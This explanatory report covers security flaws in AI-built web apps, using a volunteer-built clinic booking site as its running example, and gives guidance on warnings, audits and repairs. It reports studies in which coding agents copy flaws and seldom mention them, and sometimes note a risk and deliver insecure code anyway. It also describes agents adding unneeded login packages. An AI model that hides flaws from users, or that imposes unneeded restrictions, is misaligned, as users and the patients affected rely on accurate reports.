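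For half of the questions, a Stack Overflow user had pointed out the flaw, so the models may have seen that comment in training. They warned in 22% to 40% of those cases. For the other half, nobody had pointed out the flaw, and the researchers renamed variables and rearranged the code to make it unfamiliar. The models warned in 12% to 17% of those cases. The clinic's code will also be new to the model, so the lower range is the better guide.

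Assistants often don't warn users about security flaws in the code they write. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 Python tasks, three times each, in July and August 2025. More than half of the answers were vulnerable. Of those, 22.0% of GPT-4o's and 13.9% of Gemini's carried a warning, even counting warnings in code comments. Most of the insecure server scripts in tests by Firouzi and colleagues also had no warning.

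The newest measurements cover agents that work on whole projects. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, had agents fill in missing pieces of real C and C++ programs in which similar code nearby contained a flaw. The agents often reproduced the flaw, and they hardly ever mentioned it in their final answers:

| Model | Whose code had the flaw | Share of flawed cases with a warning | Source |
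|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | The user's | 13% to 28% | Sajadi and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | The user's | 12% to 22% | Sajadi and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The user's | 17% to 40% | Sajadi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | The model's | 22.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The model's | 13.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | The model's | 5.9% | Sun and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The model's | 11.8% | Sun and colleagues |
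| GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3, GPT-6 Astra | The model's | 0% | Sun and colleagues |

These rows don't show that newer models warn less. The C and C++ tasks involved subtle memory errors, and a warning counted only if the final answer named the specific error. With 20 tasks and five attempts at each, 11.8% is at most 12 answers. Nobody has published the same measurement for open ports or missing access rules, which current models might well mention more often.

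The agents could often find the flaw when asked. Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review the code they had just written and say whether it contained any bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the flaw in 64.2% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%. *SecureVibe* (2026), which proposes a different way to train coding agents, attributes much insecure code to agents that don't plan or test for unstated security requirements.

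Automatically reviewing every change might help, but the researchers asked only about code that really was flawed, so their result doesn't show how often such reviews would raise false alarms. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, an earlier study, gives some reason to worry about false alarms. In that study, Claude Code reviewed nine scripts with instructions to list no more than five problems in each. It listed 45 in total, five for every script. Some were serious, but others were as minor as leftover code that does nothing. A volunteer who gets five problems from every review can't tell which sites are dangerous.

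A flaw that nobody mentions can also spread to new code. Across the C and C++ tasks, the share of working, secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code nearby was insecure than when it was secure. For new web backends, the gap was 7.8 points. Most agents' explanations cited the nearby code as their model. At the clinic, an assistant building the staff pages in June could copy a page from March that has no access check.

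### What 14 engineers did without a flag

Professional developers might be expected to ask about security themselves. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security and AI tools, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's command-line agent. Each engineer picked a task, such as adding a page for updating user profiles or finding a fault in an upload program. The instructions didn't mention security.

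None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been interviewed about it. (One passage of the paper gives the number as 12 of 14.) Only two caught a flaw that the task hadn't described. One, with about a year and a half of experience, saw that the new profile page took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other finished the task and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent mentioned attacks that overload a site, which the engineer admitted not having thought of.

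Neither seniority nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who would catch a flaw, though a sample of 14 is too small to show much about that. The main result fits the Copilot study by Mousavi and colleagues, in which only two of 44 professional developers deliberately mentioned security in their prompts, even though the researchers had told them all that security would count.

The volunteer couldn't have spotted the profile flaw, but could have asked whether anything was still unsafe. Anyone can ask that question, but it takes expertise to know that it is worth asking and to judge the answer. An assistant's maker could have the agent ask itself the question each time.

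### Four ways to respond

An assistant that mentions every doubtful setting would overwhelm the volunteer with warnings. Before flagging a setting, it can consider how serious the harm would be, whether anyone could undo that harm, whether the assistant can establish the facts itself, and whether the user could judge how to answer a question about it. These considerations lead to four responses. The scheme is inferred from the evidence above and has not been tested with novices.

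| Response | When it fits | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the safe setting silently | It costs the user nothing, and changing it later is easy | Keep port 5432 closed to the internet |
| Choose the safe setting and say so | It may get in the user's way or cost money | Open port 22 only to the volunteer's address |
| Ask before acting | Only the user knows the relevant fact, or the step is hard to undo | Find out who needs to see the whole calendar |
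| Stop until a check passes | The harm would be serious and lasting, and the assistant can test for it | Keep the site offline while strangers can read bookings |

The assistant should make a security choice without mentioning it when the volunteer has nothing to decide. Patients never connect directly to the database port, so they lose nothing if the assistant closes it. They also lose nothing if the assistant stores passwords in a form that a thief can't easily reverse. Announcing every such choice would make the important messages harder to find.

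An assistant should flag a safe choice that will cause a puzzling problem later. If the strict rule for port 22 locks the volunteer out in April, an agent that is told only about the error may "fix" it by opening the port to everybody. A sentence explaining the rule, saved in March in the project's notes where a later session can find it, could prevent that.

Asking about security works only if the user can answer. A volunteer building a clinic's booking system can only guess at "Should I enable a row-level security policy on this table?" but knows the answer to "Should the receptionist see every patient's booking?", which the assistant can turn into an access rule. Bappy and colleagues suggest that, before generating sensitive code, tools require engineers to confirm the security requirements. Novices asked to do this in technical terms would click "yes" each time without understanding the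 requirements.

An assistant should also ask before deleting anything, because the only copy of last year's appointments can't be recreated, unlike a firewall rule, which someone can rewrite in an hour.

An assistant should stop when a later repair couldn't undo the harm. For example, it can close a publicly readable database table, but it can't retrieve names that somebody has already copied. It doesn't need to ask the volunteer whether the table is safe, because it can check by trying to read the table without logging in. It should explain the delay and keep working on the fix while the site is offline, so that the volunteer isn't left stuck.

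None of these cases neatly covers a question where the harm could be serious and neither the assistant nor the volunteer can work out the answer, such as whether the clinic may lawfully keep patient records with a particular hosting company. A good assistant would keep real patient data out of the system, continue building with invented bookings, and name the kind of person who can decide, such as whoever handles data protection for the clinic.

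### Ten flags for the clinic

| Stage | Trigger | Check the assistant can run | Message to the volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the server | **Open port:** a rule admits the whole internet to a login or database port | Try to connect from an unrelated computer | "Anyone on the internet could try to guess the database password, so I have closed that door; bookings still work." |
| Building the site | **Missing access rule:** a page or table holds personal details | Request a booking without logging in, then as a different test patient | "A stranger can read your patients' names and reasons for visiting, so I am keeping the site offline until I fix this." |
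| Building the site | **Temporary bypass:** somebody switched off a login or check to get past an error | Repeat the blocked request and see whether it now succeeds | "I turned off the login check to find a fault, and I need to turn it back on before patients use the site." |
| Publishing | **Secret in the repository:** a key appears in shared files or in the page's code | Search the files, their history and the code that browsers download | "The key to your email account is in a public file, so we need to replace it; deleting the file isn't enough." |
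| Publishing | **Public storage:** the site saves files that contain patient details | Open a stored test file without logging in | "Anyone with the right link can download your backups, so I am making them private." |
| Publishing | **Default password:** an account still has the password from its first setup | Try the well-known starter passwords on the clinic's own login page | "The staff login still uses 'admin' as its password; please choose a new one before you share the address." |
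| Running the site | **No updates:** no person or program installs security fixes | Compare installed versions with current ones and look for an update schedule | "Nobody is installing security fixes on this server; may I set it to do that every Sunday night?" |
| Running the site | **Untested backup:** copies exist, but nobody has restored one | Restore the latest copy to a private test database and count the appointments | "I tried last night's backup and it was empty, so you would lose every booking if the server failed." |
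| Running the site | **Unwatched expiry:** a domain, certificate or payment card will run out | Read the end dates and see who receives the reminders | "Your web address runs out on March 14, and the reminder goes to a volunteer who has left." |
| Retiring a copy | **Leftover DNS record:** the clinic deletes a site that had its own name | Look up each of the clinic's names and compare it with what the clinic still owns | "The name trial.clinic.example still leads to the copy you deleted, and a stranger could put their own page there." |

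The last flag should come before the deletion if possible, since the safe order is to remove the record first.

Where the agent runs affects what some of these checks can find. If it runs on the server, it could reach port 5432 even with a perfect firewall and report a problem that doesn't exist. If it runs on the volunteer's laptop, it could make the same mistake about port 22, because the strict rule allows connections from that address. Testing from an unrelated machine avoids both errors. The access test needs two invented patients, to check whether one can read the other's booking. The agent should run these tests only on systems that belong to the clinic, and delete the restored backup afterward, because it is one more copy of the patients' data.

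Only a few of the ten problems should stop a launch, such as readable patient details, an exposed key or a disabled login check. A missing update schedule should not, because it does no harm in the first week, but the assistant should raise it again if nobody has acted by the second week.

### A poor warning and a better one

Suppose the agent has finished the booking page, and the appointments table has no rule. At the end of a 600-word summary, under the heading "Next steps", it writes:

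> Note: for production, consider enabling RLS on public tables and tightening ingress CIDRs in line with security best practices.

Every part of this is correct. But the volunteer doesn't recognize terms such as RLS (row-level security) and can see that the site works. "Consider" also makes the step sound optional. A better message would come first and be about the patients:

> The booking page works, but I haven't put it online yet. I opened it without logging in and could read all twelve test bookings, including the reason for each visit. I can change it so that patients see only their own. Does anyone besides the receptionist need to see the full calendar?

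In this version, the agent reports a test it ran, so the volunteer doesn't have to take a general principle on trust. The agent describes the consequence, takes responsibility for the repair and ends with a question the volunteer can answer. It doesn't explain row-level security, which the volunteer can ask about later.

The models seem able to give detailed warnings. Sajadi and colleagues found that when the three models did warn, they often explained the cause, the possible attack and the fix more fully than the people who answered on Stack Overflow. A novice, though, would find a repair more useful than a full explanation.

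### Warning fatigue and false alarms

People who see many warnings stop reading them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about unsafe connections but only 33% of Firefox's. They also clicked past about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and a tenth of Firefox's. People evidently heed some warnings, and design probably explains part of the difference between the browsers, although their users may also differ.

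Programmers are no more attentive to security warnings. Sajadi and colleagues also examined 3,794 ChatGPT conversations that developers shared publicly in 2023. ChatGPT brought up security first in 69 of them. The user took up the subject in 14 and ignored it in 49, and the other six ended there. Many of the remarks were of the "always keep security in mind" kind, and ignoring those seems reasonable.

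Bappy and colleagues cite two further studies of developers. Johnson and colleagues (2013) found that programmers neglect code scanners partly because they misread the warnings or lack the context to judge how serious they are. Serafini and colleagues showed developers doctored ChatGPT answers. Many accepted insecure suggestions, but security prompts and warning messages reduced how often they used insecure code. Warnings can therefore work at least once in a laboratory, but nobody knows how the volunteer would react to the fortieth warning.

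The assistant can best save the volunteer's attention by fixing what it can and flagging only the rest. Most of the ten flags need at most one sentence, and some are unnecessary if the assistant sets things up safely in March.

False alarms take up the same attention as real warnings. In a hypothetical example, an assistant checks a volunteer's site for ten possible faults, each present on one site in five. If the checks catch 90% of real faults and wrongly report 10% of sound settings, the volunteer gets on average 1.8 true warnings and 0.8 false ones. If they wrongly report 30% of sound settings, the average number of false warnings rises to 2.4, and the volunteer would be right to ignore a warning more often than not.

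The agent has a strong reason to test the live site before it says anything. A table without an access rule may hold only a bakery's menu, whereas a request that returns a patient's name without a login is strong evidence of a leak. It isn't proof, since some directories publish names on purpose, but the volunteer can tell the agent whether the list is meant to be public.

### Whose risk it is

Some users will resent an assistant that overrules them. A person who wants a public photo album without a login is entitled to one. In Andročec's experiment, agents added unneeded login packages to applications that had no accounts. If only the user is at risk, the assistant can mention the risk once and then do as the user asks.

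At the clinic, most of the risk falls on the patients, who aren't in the chat and didn't agree to it. The volunteer can't waive the patients' privacy by typing "just make it work", so a readable appointments table justifies a firmer response than a weak password on somebody's private recipe site. But an agent that leaves the site offline should say so, and not pretend that publishing failed for technical reasons.

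Professionals often loosen a setting on purpose to find a fault, and they complain that an assistant that objects every time is a nuisance. The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how a model's response depends on when the user states such a choice. A typical preference in the experiment was for an unsafe method "for ease of debugging". When the request itself included the preference, GPT-4o warned in 67.4% of its vulnerable answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 57.5%, far more often than when no preference was stated.

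The result was very different when the preference came from the assistant's long-term memory, which carries facts about the user between sessions. Vulnerable answers rose from 53.0% to 64.0% for GPT-4o and from 55.0% to 70.3% for Gemini. Only 27.6% and 15.2% of those vulnerable answers, respectively, included warnings, and the answers seldom mentioned that a stored preference had influenced them. In one case, Gemini warned about a risky way of loading data when it had no such memory, but with the memory it wrote the risky code without a warning.

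An assistant can respect a deliberate test and still limit it. If the test uses invented patients on a machine that outsiders can't reach, and the assistant records what it switched off and when to switch it back on, it has no reason to object. If the volunteer then asks to publish, the assistant should treat the bypass as unfinished work, whatever user preferences its memory contains. In the same study, a filter that screened such preferences before the assistant stored them caught all the risky entries tested, and the vulnerability rate returned to its level without memory.

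The most serious objection is that a warning can protect the company more than the user. If the agent writes "ensure proper access controls before launch" and the volunteer launches, it will look as if the volunteer ignored advice. The agents in the replays by Deng and colleagues sometimes recognized a risk, noted it and delivered the insecure code anyway. Lovable's documentation makes the user responsible for an app's security. That is a normal arrangement between two companies with lawyers and engineers, but the volunteer can't meaningfully carry that responsibility.

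A company could test whether its assistant's warnings do more than shift blame to users by counting how many of the flagged flaws are gone a month later. If novices act on only one warning in ten, the other nine have no effect, and the company should replace them with safe defaults or have the assistant stop before publishing. An assistant with access to the live site could collect this figure without a survey, though the company would need the owners' permission.

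### What published rules and official guidance ask for

The rules that AI companies publish for their models' behavior support flagging in general terms. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, including expressing uncertainty, controlling side effects and giving users what they need "to make their own informed decisions". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents have to fill in details that the user left out while carefully controlling real-world effects. A firewall rule is one such detail, and it has real-world effects.

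Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives an example close to the clinic's case. A user who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. That suits a programmer, who can decide what to do about the other bugs, but it may not be enough for a novice, who can only ask for a repair.

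Government guidance mostly addresses the companies that make software. In 2023 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with partners that included the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It asks manufacturers to make their products safe as delivered, eliminate default passwords, and warn customers that departing from the safe settings increases their risk. By the same principle, an assistant would need to explain a loose firewall rule but not a strict one. Too often the volunteer now gets an explanation of the strict rule and none of the loose one. The guidance predates vibe coding, however, and leaves open who the manufacturer is when an AI company's agent builds a clinic's site on a third company's servers.

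The *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions* (2025), from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), offers text that developers can put in the file of standing instructions an agent reads before it starts. It also recommends having the assistant look for problems in its own answer and then improve it. The review results from Sun and colleagues suggest that such a self-review would catch a fair number of flaws.

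The volunteer has never opened an instruction file and won't read a guide for developers. Sun and colleagues therefore also address the makers of coding agents, who could build security guidance into the default instructions and add a review after each change. An agent built this way would check the clinic's appointments page before launch, even if the volunteer typed only the original one-line request.

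## Finding and clearing the debt in services already running

A more careful agent can make the next clinic's site safer, but flaws already online stay there until someone finds and fixes them. Suppose the volunteer who built the booking site leaves in December, and the receptionist inherits it with a laptop and two passwords. The site works, but nobody remembers all its parts. The steps below would suit either of them, and a coding agent can do most of the typing.

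### An audit in seven steps

The receptionist should test only systems that belong to the clinic, use invented patients, and make a backup before changing anything.

| Step | What shows that it is done | What a novice is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every account, server, database, name and secret | Every charge on the card statement matches an entry, and every entry has a responsible person | Free accounts, and anything in the departed volunteer's own name |
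| 2. Look at the site from outside | A signed-out visitor and a second test patient both fail to open a booking that exists | A test run while still logged in |
| 3. Compare DNS records with the list | Every record leads to something the clinic still owns | A record that leads to somebody else's working page |
| 4. Replace exposed secrets | The old key gets an error, and reminders still go out | Keys that somebody pasted into a chat |
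| 5. Close what nobody needs | The outside test can't reach it, and nobody has missed it | Old backups and test logins |
| 6. Fix the rest, worst first | The attack that worked before now fails, and patients can still book | The same mistake on other pages |
| 7. Record what remains | Each leftover flaw has a reason, a name and a date | Putting the date in somebody's calendar |

The receptionist can list the clinic's accounts by checking card statements for paid services and searching its inbox for "verify your email" to find free ones. The receptionist then opens each account and notes its resources, who can log in and what data it holds. AWS shows most resources one region at a time, so a trial server in Ohio doesn't appear on the page for Frankfurt. The list should give each secret's name and location but never its value.

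**The outside look.** A phone on mobile data works well, with a private browsing window so that a saved login doesn't affect the test. If browsers query the database directly, as on Supabase, the web pages show only part of what a stranger can get. This command asks for one row of the appointments table using only the public key:

```
curl "https://PROJECT.supabase.co/rest/v1/appointments?select=*&limit=1" \
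  -H "apikey: PUBLIC_KEY"
```

(`PROJECT` and `PUBLIC_KEY` stand for the clinic's own values.) If the request returns a booking, anyone on the internet can get it too. An empty list, `[]`, means either that the access rules work or that the table has no rows, so the receptionist should add a test booking first. Every other table needs the same request. The receptionist should also try logging in with a wrong password twenty times. If the login page never slows down or locks, a program can keep guessing passwords. WeLiveSecurity's *Is that new (vibe coded) app safe?* lists this as a common flaw.

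If strangers can read real bookings, the receptionist should take the site offline, save the server and database logs, and tell whoever handles data protection before continuing the audit. The logs may show whether anyone copied the data. A clinic in the European Union normally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to report it to the regulator.

**DNS records.** The receptionist has to compare the records in the domain account with the resources in the hosting accounts. Opening each name in a browser isn't enough, because a name that a stranger has taken over leads to a working page. An agent that can't access the domain account can work from a text file of exported DNS records.

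**Secrets.** Deleting a leaked key from a file does not revoke it, because the email service checks every request against its own list of valid keys. The receptionist should create a new key, put it on the server, send a test reminder, and only then cancel the old key at the email service. Cancelling first stops the reminders, and skipping the last step leaves the leaked key valid. Supabase's public key does not need replacing, but the server key does if it has ever been in a public file or a chat.

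It is safer to switch off an old server for a few weeks before deleting it, in case somebody uses it once a month. Firewalls often have separate rules for IPv4 and IPv6, the older and newer kinds of internet address, so a port can be closed on one and open on the other.

**Fixing the rest.** A scan can produce more findings than a receptionist can deal with. Waseem and colleagues ran an AI-based scanner on seven small vibe-coded prototypes and got 970 findings. The scanner rated 801 of them high severity, though the published severity counts add up to only 914. The order of repair should depend on how much harm a flaw could do and who can reach it. A page that shows bookings to anyone online comes first. One that shows them to any logged-in patient comes close behind, because anyone can open an account. A flaw that only staff can reach can wait a week or two, and a missing log setting can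 wait longer. In Veracode's 2026 data, only 11.3% of flaws were both severe and likely to be exploited, so the urgent list is probably short.

**The record.** Some flaws will remain, and an entry for one of them could read:

> The package that sends reminders is out of date. Updating it broke the calendar on December 5. The receptionist will try again on January 9.

Without the last sentence, this note would be like the comment about a future password check that nobody acted on in the audit by Deng and colleagues.

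### How much an AI reviewer overlooks

The receptionist will probably ask an AI model to look for security problems, and the wording of the request affects what it finds. Firouzi and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote secure scripts in only 7% of tests, also had both models review 430 existing Ansible and Puppet scripts from GitHub. Human reviewers had found security weaknesses in 341 of them. Given a general request to analyze the code from a security perspective, GPT-4o detected 42% of the weaknesses and Gemini 51%.

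A guided prompt then told the models to identify the tool, list its typical weaknesses, and check both the code and the comments for each one. ChatGPT's F1 score, which combines the share of weaknesses found with the share of reports that are correct, rose from 58% to 89%, and Gemini's from 66% to 74%.

The improvement was narrower than those scores suggest. The published detection rates imply that about nine-tenths of ChatGPT's additional detections were either passwords written into the code or suspicious comments such as "TODO", and the guided prompt had told it to read the comments. Gemini found 16 of the 27 unencrypted connections in the Ansible scripts with the general prompt but none with the guided one, so running both prompts would be better than choosing one. ChatGPT gave explicit corrections in only 15% of cases and Gemini in only 5%. Otherwise they offered general advice, which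 is of little use to someone who can't write the correction.

Both models date from 2024. Bin Bari (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, tested newer ones on Terraform files for AWS that contained 86 misconfigurations. Three scanners with fixed rules, including Tfsec, checked the same files. Each model reviewed them twice, once with instructions alone and once with labeled examples of similar code:

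| Reviewer | Found without examples | Found with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tfsec | 79 of 86 | – |
| Checkov | 75 | – |
| Terrascan | 45 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 74 |
| o4-mini | 65 | 53 |
| Devstral 2 | 47 | 58 |

The thesis's results support using language models alongside rule-based scanners, though it concludes that the models could replace them. Sonnet found three more misconfigurations than Tfsec but raised more false alarms. About 41% of its reports were correct, compared with 49% of Tfsec's. Tfsec was better on public storage and excessive permissions, while Sonnet was better on passwords in the code and test settings left in a live system. Bin Bari also drafted the list of correct answers with Tfsec before checking it by hand. That favors Tfsec, and a model that found a real flaw missing from the list would have been marked wrong.

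AI reviews also vary from one run to the next. Snyk (2026) had Claude review the same JavaScript code five times under identical conditions. The findings that matched Snyk's own rule-based scanner were stable. Of 161 others, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. Snyk sells the scanner it used as the reference, and some of the unstable findings may have been false alarms. Even so, one clean review is weak evidence that a site is safe. Feng, in *How Replit Secures AI-Generated Code*, also found that AI-only scans gave inconsistent results for code that did the same thing, and that adding rule-based tools helped. Pixee's *Why AI Can't Audit Its Own Code, and What Should* notes that Replit published that study and sells the combination it tested.

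An AI reviewer is much more reliable when it tries to exploit the flaws it suspects. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, about 56% of the distinct flaws suspected from reading code were real, compared with 92% of those that an agent's test also supported. The receptionist should therefore ask the agent to demonstrate each flaw with a test patient before repairing it. The initial reading took about 39 minutes of computing time and 14 million tokens per application, which a small clinic could plausibly afford once or twice a year.

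### Scans built into the platforms

Some platforms run some of the security checks themselves. The quick scan that Lovable (2026) introduced in June takes 10 to 15 seconds and doesn't read the application's code, so it can't detect a page that shows one patient another's booking. Lovable's deep scan reads the code and takes two to four minutes. Replit's *Agent security scans* describes a similar review that combines a model with rule-based tools, is available to paying customers and can take up to 15 minutes. According to Laizāns, Supabase has a checker that flags tables without row-level security, overly loose policies and exposed sensitive columns.

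These tools have improved. Lovable's 2025 scan checked only whether a table had any policy. According to Lovable's current documentation, it now detects rules that give everyone access. But users can still publish with unresolved critical findings unless an administrator has blocked that.

The timing of the scans matters more for an inherited site. Lovable's checks run again only if something relevant has changed since the last run, and only customers on Enterprise, its most expensive plan, can schedule the deep scan. If nobody has touched the site since spring, the receptionist has to open the Security page and start the checks, which are free.

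No independent test seems to have measured how many flaws any of these platform scans miss. Lovable reports that ignored findings fell by about 20% after it let the scanner remember users' earlier decisions, but that figure reflects how useful people found the results rather than how many flaws the scan missed. The memory could also hurt a novice who dismisses a real warning, because the scanner becomes less likely to repeat it.

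### How long flaws stay open

Finding a flaw doesn't mean that anyone will fix it soon. Veracode followed flaws in its customers' applications until a later scan no longer found them:

| | All flaws | Flaws in other people's packages |
|---|---|---|
| Half are gone after | 243 days | 358 days |
| Still open after one year | 42% | 49% |
| Still open after two years | 28% | 31% |
| Still open after five years | 10% | 8% |

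About nine in ten flaws therefore disappear within five years, but that is a long time for a clinic to leave its bookings exposed. The typical organization fixes about 10% of its flaws a month, and the best performers fix about 16%. According to Cyentia's *2025 State of Software Security*, which covers the previous year's Veracode data, the fastest organizations fixed half their flaws in five weeks, while the slowest quarter took more than a year.

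A flaw that disappears from a scan may still exist. Veracode noticed applications in which thousands of findings closed at once, often because a developer had scanned the wrong files and then the right ones. The top 0.01% of these events accounted for more than a tenth of all closures, so Veracode removed mass closures from the analysis. The receptionist could make the same mistake by scanning last month's copy of the project. Repeating the attack on the live site avoids this mistake.

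These figures come from organizations that scan their software and mostly employ developers. No comparable data exist for novices, whose repair times are probably longer because many of them never scan at all. Even owners who know about a flaw may leave it unfixed. 404 Media's *App for Quitting Porn Leaked Users' Masturbation Habits* describes a founder who thanked a researcher for reporting an open database and promised a quick fix. When a reporter later created an account, the researcher could still see it in the database. The article doesn't say whether AI built the app. Platforms can also be slow to fix flaws. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes one that a researcher had already disclosed.

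### Cheap repair without an owner

AI reduces the work each repair takes, which could greatly speed up clearing the debt. Suppose the clinic's site has 12 open flaws and gains one more each month as its packages age. The receptionist spends an hour a month with an agent that attempts four repairs. Three succeed, and one of the four changes introduces a new flaw. The number of open flaws then falls by one a month and reaches zero in a year. An agent that attempts eight repairs in the same hour, with the same rates of success and new flaws, clears them in four months. If nobody asks the agent for repairs, its speed doesn't help, and the site has 24 flaws after a year.

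(The numbers are invented, but failed repairs are real. When Waseem and colleagues asked an assistant to correct a display error in one of their prototypes, it added hundreds of lines on each attempt and the error remained. They eventually found a simple mismatch between two parts of the program by reading the code, which the receptionist can't do.)

Automatic repair on the platforms still requires an active user. Lovable's optional auto-fix runs only when the user sends the agent a new request, so a site whose owner has stopped building gets no repairs this way. With each request, the agent looks at up to three findings from the quick checks, and the repairs use the customer's credits.

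The clinic could instead schedule an agent to scan and repair the site every night. This would work well for routine package updates, but the agent would need permanent access to patient data. The site would also still need an owner, though one with less work to do, to notice if a repair emptied the calendar, pay the bill and tell the agent which staff have left.

Attackers don't need the owner's cooperation to find an open database. 404 Media reports that Trail of Bits used Claude to make a tool that searches for the same kind of database, so an abandoned site gets easier to find even if its code never changes.

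### When to move or shut down

A reasonable rule is to keep the site only if a named person will spend that hour every month and can get into every account on the list. If the same serious flaw comes back after two repairs, the clinic should stop relying on the agent and either pay an expert or move. Deng and colleagues advise treating vibe-coded applications as prototypes that people shouldn't casually expose to real users, and a site full of patients' names is already in real use.

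How much work the clinic has left depends on where it moves. A building platform such as Lovable runs the servers but leaves the access rules to the owner. One company's spokesperson, asked about the public apps that RedAccess found, told Axios that an app being public is not alone evidence of a security flaw and that privacy settings take one click to change. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports that Lovable took a similar position over the app with 18,000 users, in which Khan had found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical. A ready-made booking product has a monthly fee and offers less choice, but its maker writes the access rules and can fix a flaw for every customer at once. The clinic still has to manage its staff accounts, and should check before signing that it can export its appointments.

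If few patients book online, the clinic can close the service and put up a plain page with its opening hours and telephone number. That page has no database, no logins and no email key, so it needs very little maintenance. The clinic can also do this temporarily while it decides.

Moving needs care because the clinic temporarily has two copies of its patients' data. The receptionist should export the appointments, check that the new system shows the same number of appointments, and point booking.clinic.example to the new provider. Once the old DNS record has expired from caches and a test booking has arrived in the new calendar, the receptionist can delete the old server, database and keys. If the law requires the clinic to keep some medical records, one private, encrypted copy with a deletion date is safer than nightly backups left in a forgotten storage bucket.
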